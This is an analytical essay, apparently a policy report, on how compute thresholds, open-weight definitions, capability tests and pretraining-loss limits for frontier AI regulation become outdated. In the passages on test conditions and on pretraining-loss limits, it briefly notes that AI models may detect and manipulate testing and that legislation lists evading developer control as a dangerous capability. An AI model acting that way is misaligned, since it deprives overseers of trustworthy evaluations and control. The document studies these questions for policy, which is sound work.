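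Developers have also moved computation from training to use. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it did better the longer it worked. People can also run many copies of a model on one problem and keep the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson, in a 2023 analysis for Epoch AI, estimated that developers could in some cases cut training compute by about nine-tenths by using ten to a hundred times as much compute to run the model on each task.

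A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A drafter could not easily add it, because customers decide how long a model works, often months after its release. A billion operations spent on a customer's question count as use, but the EU's method treats them as synthetic data generation if the developer keeps the answer to train the next model. High running costs limit how many people can run a model for a long time, although a well-funded attacker might need to do so only once.

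Compute thresholds also don't distinguish between operations of different precision. Chips can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster but less precisely, in 8. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may therefore double its operation count on the same hardware without getting a better model. Nesov says 8-bit arithmetic was about twice as fast as 16-bit on older Nvidia chips and is 4.4 times as fast on the company's new Rubin chips. A difference of that size can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered.

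### The defence of a first filter

Heim and Koessler knew most of these weaknesses in 2024 and called compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They defended thresholds only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They argued that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and that the results should decide which safeguards it needs. A law could require some precautions at once, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They thought most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

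They also compare compute with alternatives. Estimates of risk, tests of ability and *effective compute*, which adjusts the compute count for better methods, would all track danger more closely. But tests come too late to serve as a first filter, and adjusting for better methods requires an agreed way to measure improvements that developers tend to keep to themselves. The number of users can later help find models that many people depend on, but it is unknown at the start.

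The filter argument answers the complaint that a threshold catches too many models. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and paperwork, and the second stage clears it. The argument is much weaker against the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, because a model below it never reaches the second stage. A lawmaker who relies on the argument should therefore set the threshold low and fund enough staff to examine the models it catches. The American state laws set their thresholds ten times higher than the EU did.

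The EU also provides a way to correct each error. A model above 10^25 is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. SB 53 allows neither, so a model at 9 × 10^25 falls outside its definition of a frontier model, however dangerous it proves to be, until the legislature changes the definition.

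SB 53's duties are light enough that applying them to more models would add fairly little burden. Newsom's administration now seems ready to regulate companies beyond the largest developers. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

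### Limits on exported computers

The United States used a computing threshold long before anyone regulated AI. During the Cold War it restricted exports of powerful computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s it measured them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total, but the two have the same advantages for regulators. A manufacturer could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design, and a customs officer did not need to know how the buyer would use the machine.

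Processors improved so quickly that the US government kept raising its limit on computer exports. From 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a civilian customer in countries such as China and Russia. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 with pictures of tanks, boasting that the government classed a personal computer as a weapon. The limit rose to 12,300 at the start of 2000, 28,000 later that year and 85,000 in 2001, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 in 2002, about 27 times the 1996 level.

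Congress had slowed the process with a 1997 law that delayed new limits for those countries until 180 days after the president told Congress about them. In 2000, Congress cut the delay to 60 days.

Seymour Goodman and colleagues, who studied the limits on computer exports for the government in the 1990s, suggested setting the limit above the performance of machines too common to control and below the performance that important military work required. If ordinary machines overtook the military requirement, no limit would work. By this reasoning, the government often had to raise the limit even though the danger was unchanged. A computer that could help design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002, but by then it was too easy to buy. A legislature that raised the 10^26 threshold because hundreds of models had crossed it would be making the same kind of decision. It would save the regulator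 time, but the models released from the rules would be no safer than before.

The unit also became outdated. Buyers could link many small computers, each legal to export, into a cluster that matched a computer too powerful to export legally. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the export controls ineffective. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only high-precision calculations and weights them by type of processor. It set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second and has since raised it to 70 trillion.

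Nvidia designed around the later controls on AI chips within weeks. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia made the A800 legal to sell by slowing the A100's connections, the feature that mattered least to its customers, while keeping the same computing speed. A year later the department dropped the connection limit and based the rule on computing power and its density on the chip.

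In January 2025 the department combined the two kinds of limit in its AI Diffusion Framework, which controlled exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, and any closed model weaker than the best published one, because there was little point in restricting a model when foreign buyers could download it or a better one. The exemption would have raised the effective limit without an amendment each time somebody released a stronger open model. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

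## How do open-weight definitions age?

The exemptions in the AI Diffusion Framework worked only if officials could tell which models were open. Developers use the word "open" loosely. Some publish a model's weights but nothing about its training data, and some call a model open before anyone can download it. Open models now face lighter regulatory duties in Europe, and the White House has planned something similar, so developers have a reason to want the label.

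### What a developer can open

A developer decides separately whether to publish a model's weights, code and training data, and what licence to attach. Running the model requires its weights and a short program, which developers usually publish. Many keep the separate training code private. Few publish the training data, partly because it may contain other people's copyrighted work.

An open-weight model's licence sets out what people may do with its weights. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models under a licence that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Neither company released its training data.

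### Definitions for different purposes

Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as open if the provider publishes its weights, with information about its architecture and use, under a "free and open-source licence". The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a licence fails if one of these rights is missing. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gave examples of terms that disqualify a model:

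- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users, as in Meta's licence

The provider cannot charge for the model, and the Commission treats advertising and most collection of personal data as payment. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

Qualifying as open brings only a small exemption. Open providers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and foreign ones do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. Open providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about either. Providers of models with systemic risk get no exemption.

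The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. Besides the weights, the developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish the data itself. Some free-software advocates thought this too weak, arguing that nobody can fully study a model without seeing its training data. The OSI replied that developers often cannot lawfully share data such as medical records. When the OSI tried out the definition, Llama 2 still failed, while OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, passed.

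The US Commerce Department focused on risk rather than freedom to study. President Biden's 2023 order had told it to examine powerful models with "widely available" weights, such as those posted on the internet. The department asked the public whether "widely available" should mean available to a certain number of people, perhaps 10,000 or a million, or simply openly published. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

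### The limit that moved with the best open model

Six months later the department's export office, BIS, wrote the AI Diffusion Framework, whose 10^26 limit applied only to models with unpublished weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule took its definition of "published" from existing export law, which counts technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further.

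The rule's other exemption was for closed models weaker than the best published one. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the comparison depended on the number of operations used in training. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie describes a further test for closed models built from open ones, based on whether the added training exceeded a 25 percent limit.

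This moving limit resembled the old test of home radio equipment, but it rose with the compute used to train the best open model, not with that model's abilities. If the best open model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations and performed as well as a closed model that took 2 × 10^26, the closed model would still have needed a licence, although foreign buyers could download its equal. In principle a developer, even a Chinese one, could also have relaxed the American export controls by spending 5 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model, publishing it, and persuading officials that it was the most advanced open model available. Every closed model trained with less compute would then have become free to export, including much better ones.

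The largest closed models would still have needed a licence under the AI diffusion rule, so *The Open Weight Paradox* is too harsh when it says the exemptions make the rule largely symbolic. Nobody found out how the moving limit would work in practice, because BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

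### Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 November

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it an "open-weight model", but at first people could use it only through the company's apps and its *API*, a paid connection for other companies' software. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted on launch day that the weights were not yet open. Moonshot kept its promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The table applies each definition to the days between the launch and the release of the weights, as if the export rule were still in force.

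| Definition | 1 November | Once the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not open | Possibly open, but probably with no exemption, because of systemic risk |
| OSI | Not open source | Not open source, unless Moonshot also publishes its training code and describes its data |
| Commerce Department report | Weights not widely available | Weights widely available |
| US export rule | Closed, so the 10^26 and 25 percent limits matter | Published, so exempt |

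In the EU, a provider's duties begin when it first makes a model available there, and the Commission counts access through an API or a web chatbot. If Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to Europeans on 23 October, it was subject to the full documentation requirements for twelve days before it could have qualified for the exemption.

The exemption probably made no difference in the end. TechNode gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. By a common approximation, training takes six operations for each active parameter and each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model would therefore reach the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

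10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. The EU also counts reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold, and Moonshot expanded that stage of training for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro therefore very likely passed the threshold, and Europe's open-source exemption is of little use to the developers of the strongest open models.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. For those twelve days, its status under the export rule could have depended on how much training Moonshot had added, which outsiders would have struggled to check.

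### Licences, gates and leaks

K3.1 Pro was only briefly between open and closed, but other models stay there. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let anyone use the model, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The Commission permits requirements to credit the developer and forbids restrictions that depend on the number of users. Moonshot's term fits both descriptions because it requires credit only from products above a user or revenue threshold.

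The EU's approach also relies on copyright, which the Commission describes as the basis of open-source licensing. Copyright may not protect weights, because a program calculates them, and courts have not settled the question. If it does not, a developer may have little power to enforce the license terms that determine whether its model is open.

Some developers restrict who can download their models. The Commission accepts identity checks, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Meta's licence for Llama 4 would fail that test because it withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the American export rule, a model with restricted downloads would not have counted as published if its recipients could not pass it on, even if a hundred thousand people had it.

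A developer can also release only part of what it has. The Commission lets a company sell a premium version with advanced features alongside the free one. This is a sensible way to fund open models, but the public may get a much weaker model than the one the developer advertises.

The definitions differ most over leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody had posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Leaked weights like these would be widely available in the Commerce Department's sense, but they would not be open under the EU's definition or the OSI's, because Meta had not granted the public a licence. The export rule's wording is harder to apply, because someone other than the owner had made the files available to the public. If a leak counted as publication, a developer with poor security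 would have escaped the controls.

### Second-hand songs

Copyright law has a similar problem with files that have left their owner. In June 1908, about three months after the piano-roll ruling, the Supreme Court held that a publisher could not control the price of a book it had already sold. Bobbs-Merrill had printed a notice in the novel *The Castaway* forbidding shops to sell it for less than a dollar, and Macy's sold it for 89 cents. Congress put this *first-sale rule* into the 1909 act and kept it in 1976. The owner of a lawful copy may sell it or give it away without permission, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. The rule isn't tied to any device, and it worked equally well for records, cassettes and compact discs.

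In 2011, ReDigi tried to extend the trade to downloads by letting people resell songs they had bought from Apple's iTunes store. Its software sent a song to ReDigi's server in small packets and deleted each packet from the seller's computer as it went, so the whole song was never in both places at once. Capitol Records sued ReDigi.

In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for the record company. Judge Leval, who had approved Google's book scanning three years earlier, wrote that ReDigi made a new copy of a song each time it put the song on a new material object, first the server and then the buyer's computer. The first-sale rule allows people only to pass on the copy they have, so someone could still lawfully sell a memory stick full of songs. Leval also rejected fair use, because ReDigi changed nothing and competed with the record companies' own sales.

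ReDigi also could not ensure that a seller did not keep a copy. Its software looked for duplicates on the seller's computer and connected devices, but it could not find one on a disk in a drawer. The first-sale rule had relied on the fact that a person who hands over a book no longer has it. That is not true of files, so the rule did not carry over to them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

One reason to base the definition on release is that a developer cannot get a model's weights back once people have downloaded them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that users can often easily remove the safeguards. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can change the model or switch it off. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider recall a model from the market. A recall would work for a model served through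 an API, but it could not remove copies from other people's computers.

A law could therefore define open-weight models as those whose weights people outside the developer's control can obtain and keep. A regulator can check this by trying to download the file. The definition doesn't depend on the licence, the file format or the amount of training compute, and it covers leaks. A developer can't avoid it without giving up what makes open weights attractive to users. The definition could work less well if developers learned to distribute encrypted weights that run only on approved chips, because people might then hold a file without controlling the model. A drafter can prepare for this by referring to control of the model instead of the download.

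Release is also a clear moment for a duty to begin, but a duty that begins after release comes too late, so the developer would have to test the model before publishing the weights. The same applies to the twelve days when Moonshot's model was in use but the company could still have held back the weights.

American policy has been moving in the other direction. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported from three unnamed sources that the government's voluntary checks for cybersecurity risk would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The article noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. But Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If officials had good reason to vet a closed model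 in March, an equally capable open one could arrive by October without any vetting. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an independent index on its release day, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

An exemption like this also gives companies a reason to publish a model's weights to escape the checks, and publication cannot be undone. The EU avoids this by denying its exemption to models with systemic risk.

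There are good reasons for leniency. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance praised open weights for lowering costs across industries. Earlier in the year, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad or premature restrictions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Congress is also considering an Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the act aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Such a law needs to define origin as well as openness, because an American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and publish the result as its own.

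The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. The foreword compares them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid to remove. Copies of a model are harder to find than routers, especially after somebody has fine-tuned and renamed them.

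AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it only if they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release, which is the right order. But "capable" would need to be defined, or a company could meet its schedule with models too weak to be useful.

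## How do capability tests age?

A law that depends on whether a model is "capable" needs a test of what the finished model can do, unlike compute thresholds and open-weight definitions, which depend on how a developer trained or released it. The Supreme Court also considered what a machine was capable of when it cleared the Betamax, but it could point to a few widespread lawful uses without measuring anything. Safety laws need measurements, and AI models can improve enough within months to make a test obsolete.

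### From a feared harm to a legal duty

Suppose lawmakers fear that a model will help an amateur make a biological weapon. To test for that, they need a chain of substitutes for a real attempt:

1. **Harm:** an amateur uses a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Task:** volunteers with ordinary science degrees attempt safe laboratory work of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine.
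3. **Score:** the examiner compares how many people in each group succeed.
4. **Cut-off:** the lawmakers decide how big the difference has to be, say twice as many successes.
5. **Duty:** a developer whose model exceeds the cut-off must guard the weights and block dangerous requests.

The task is the weakest part of a capability test. Volunteers who do well at a safe exercise might still fail at the real task, and a determined attacker may have more time and money than any volunteer.

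Drafters can also name a harm without specifying the test for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets one threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy names the harm and the protections that should follow, but no task, score or cut-off. In Kaplow's terms, "significantly" makes this a standard, whereas a cut-off such as "twice as many successes" would make it a rule. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify the tests in advance, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

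When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what, as it did in 1973 when the medical publisher could not show that it had lost subscriptions. In May 2025 Anthropic put its stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

Capability tests have the advantage of examining the model itself, however the developer made it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the abilities that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone. A model that has passed that frontier through reasoning training or distillation can fall below a compute threshold, but a good test of weapons knowledge would flag it. The test would also clear a huge model with no dangerous knowledge.

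Capability tests offer less certainty than compute thresholds. A developer can work out how much compute it will use before training a model, but not how the model will score, and two competent examiners may get different results from the same model.

### Tests in legislation

The EU AI Act relies on capabilities more than its well-known compute threshold suggests. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities". Under the Act, regulators should assess those capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. When the Commission itself designates a model, its criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. Other criteria are unrelated to ability, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users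 in the EU.

The Act names no benchmark and sets no score, so it does not become obsolete when a particular test does. But it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A model that met this definition in 2025 could fail to meet it by 2027 because its rivals had improved, even though it would be no safer. A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run has the same problem.

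The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, leaves much of the detail to the companies. Developers may sign it to show compliance with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, such as help with weapons or loss of control, signatories define tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe capabilities that the company's current model hasn't reached, so that the framework still applies as models improve.

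California came close to putting a list of abilities in its statute. In July 2025 a draft of SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025):

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack
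- commit acts such as theft, extortion or a violent felony with limited human intervention
- evade the control of its developer or user

By September legislators had moved the phrase into the definition of "catastrophic risk". A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that the change was substantive. The cyberattack item now covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker no longer counts. The definition also centres on a foreseeable risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so an ability matters only as a possible cause of such an incident.

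SB 53 still requires capability thresholds, but the companies write them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and must then comply with that framework. Companies can therefore update the thresholds for new abilities without an amendment to the law. The drawback is that a company can make its thresholds harder for the state to enforce by writing them vaguely.

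### When a test runs out

A test can only measure abilities within its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that nobody can tell them apart. Its formula for a model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* describes how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The curve is flat at both ends. Two early language models would both score zero on a very hard mathematics test even if one were far better than the other, and two strong recent models would both ace an easy one.

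The Remote Labor Index is a good example because it is harder to get a top score on than a school exam. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and the score is the share of projects where people judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

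That is a rise of about 3.3 in the formula's exponent over thirteen months. A second, equal rise would take the best score to about 95 percent by the end of 2027, leaving the index little to measure. If a lawmaker had set a cut-off of 25 percent in October 2025, ten times the best score at the time, it would have seemed generous. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent, so the cut-off would not have covered either model, while Fable 5.2 would have been far above it.

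Ho and colleagues' method partly solves this problem by putting many tests on a single scale. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Suppose a law sets a cut-off of 80 percent on a test with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 5, and the test becomes too easy for newer models. The formula predicts that a model exactly at the cut-off would score about 25 percent on a new test with a difficulty of 1.5 and the same slope. A regulator could therefore switch tests and keep the cut-off at roughly the same level of capability.

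The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A general index could therefore mislead a regulator worried about pathogens if a developer had trained its model mainly to write software.

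### Effort, test conditions and baselines

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index when Anthropic ran it at high effort. A forum post about the release of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that outside testers with limited access can miss dangerous abilities that users, who have far more time, eventually discover. The post noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to test as hard as a realistic attacker would.

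Testers may not know which model they are testing. According to the newsletter *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, Claude Fable 5 sometimes fell back to a weaker model, and professional testers could not readily tell when. The newsletter's chart shows a fallback rate of 100 percent on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use, whereas a restaurant's floor stays the same size when an inspector measures it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If so, a reassuring score on an unchanged test will be weaker evidence each year.

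The meaning of a score also depends on what the examiner compares it with. If volunteers in the control group may use last year's chatbot, each new model adds only a little help and none reaches the threshold, even if the total help since 2023 is large. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold applies when a model can replace scarce human experts that a team would otherwise need, and Anthropic suggests in a footnote imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 has a similar safeguard. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

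### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Some of the hardest abilities to test are those that speed up AI research. A model that improves its successors could quickly bring every other danger closer. The large developers have all written thresholds for this, but they differ in how much acceleration they require and what they measure it against.

| Framework | How much acceleration | Compared with |
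|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("critical" level) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (first level) | Substantially faster progress, for example twice as fast | 2020–2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without much help from AI |

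OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have an alternative test of what AI can do in place of researchers. Anthropic's test applies when its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, "twice" could mean either doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. The current version defines it as two years' progress in one year. If compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold, so two years' progress is an 81-fold gain.

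The choice of baseline matters just as much. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A company that measured from 2022 might have declared its threshold nearly met before AI was doing much of the research. Anthropic compares progress with the fastest earlier rate to prevent that.

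In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the evidence suggested less than a twofold acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

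A measurement this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted the same public evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

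On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers doubled progress that the company will "observe or expect".

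Including expectations fixes the worst delay in this kind of test, which is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that in the past it had failed to identify such accelerations until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast unless they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

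Crossing the threshold brings duties, though mostly soft ones. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, run ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that outside experts review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals in its safety roadmap ambitious but not hard commitments. Soft duties may make it easier for a company to admit that it has met a threshold. If the law required it to stop training at a factor of 2, its researchers would be under great pressure to find a figure just below 2.

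### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure simpler than any set of tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track how well their models predict text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. This measure, *pretraining loss*, which he also calls log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over a sample of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50 percent.

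Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is his best argument for a general measure, because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen ability.

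Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm. It also has an advantage over capability tests because the developer knows it as soon as pre-training ends, before anyone uses the model. But loss also falls at an uneven pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures for 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, loss would take eleven months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68, and at the new rate about seven weeks.

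Kaplan wrote his article of 4 December as a reply to Pachocki. He welcomed OpenAI's data, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- Loss does not show the gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can move the number by changing how it trains a model or how it formats the evaluation.
- A limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

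Kaplan illustrated the first drawback with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss shows roughly the least a model can do, not the most.

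The number also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens gets a loss per token of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 gets 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger range. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

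Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on ordinary English is infinite, so it passes any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with a company that had an honest reason to train on something other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep finding better methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think even a temporary delay is worth having.

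Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with a set of measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public cannot use. METR had something close to that access at Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence. A law built on such measures would therefore also have to give a regulator the right to see what the auditors saw.

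## Can general legal standards govern frontier AI on their own?

Compute thresholds, open-weight definitions and capability tests require lawmakers to choose something to measure, and that choice can be out of date within months. Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should mostly avoid making such choices and that existing law can handle AI, as it handled earlier technologies.

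### The case for doing less

Dickinson uses "general-purpose law" to mean compensation for harm, the enforcement of contracts, legal protection for people and property, and criminal punishment. The most important part for AI safety is *negligence*, which requires a person who fails to take reasonable care to compensate the people injured by that failure. Fraud and consumer-protection law are just as general, so a company that lies about the safety of its product breaks them whether it sells elevators or chatbots.

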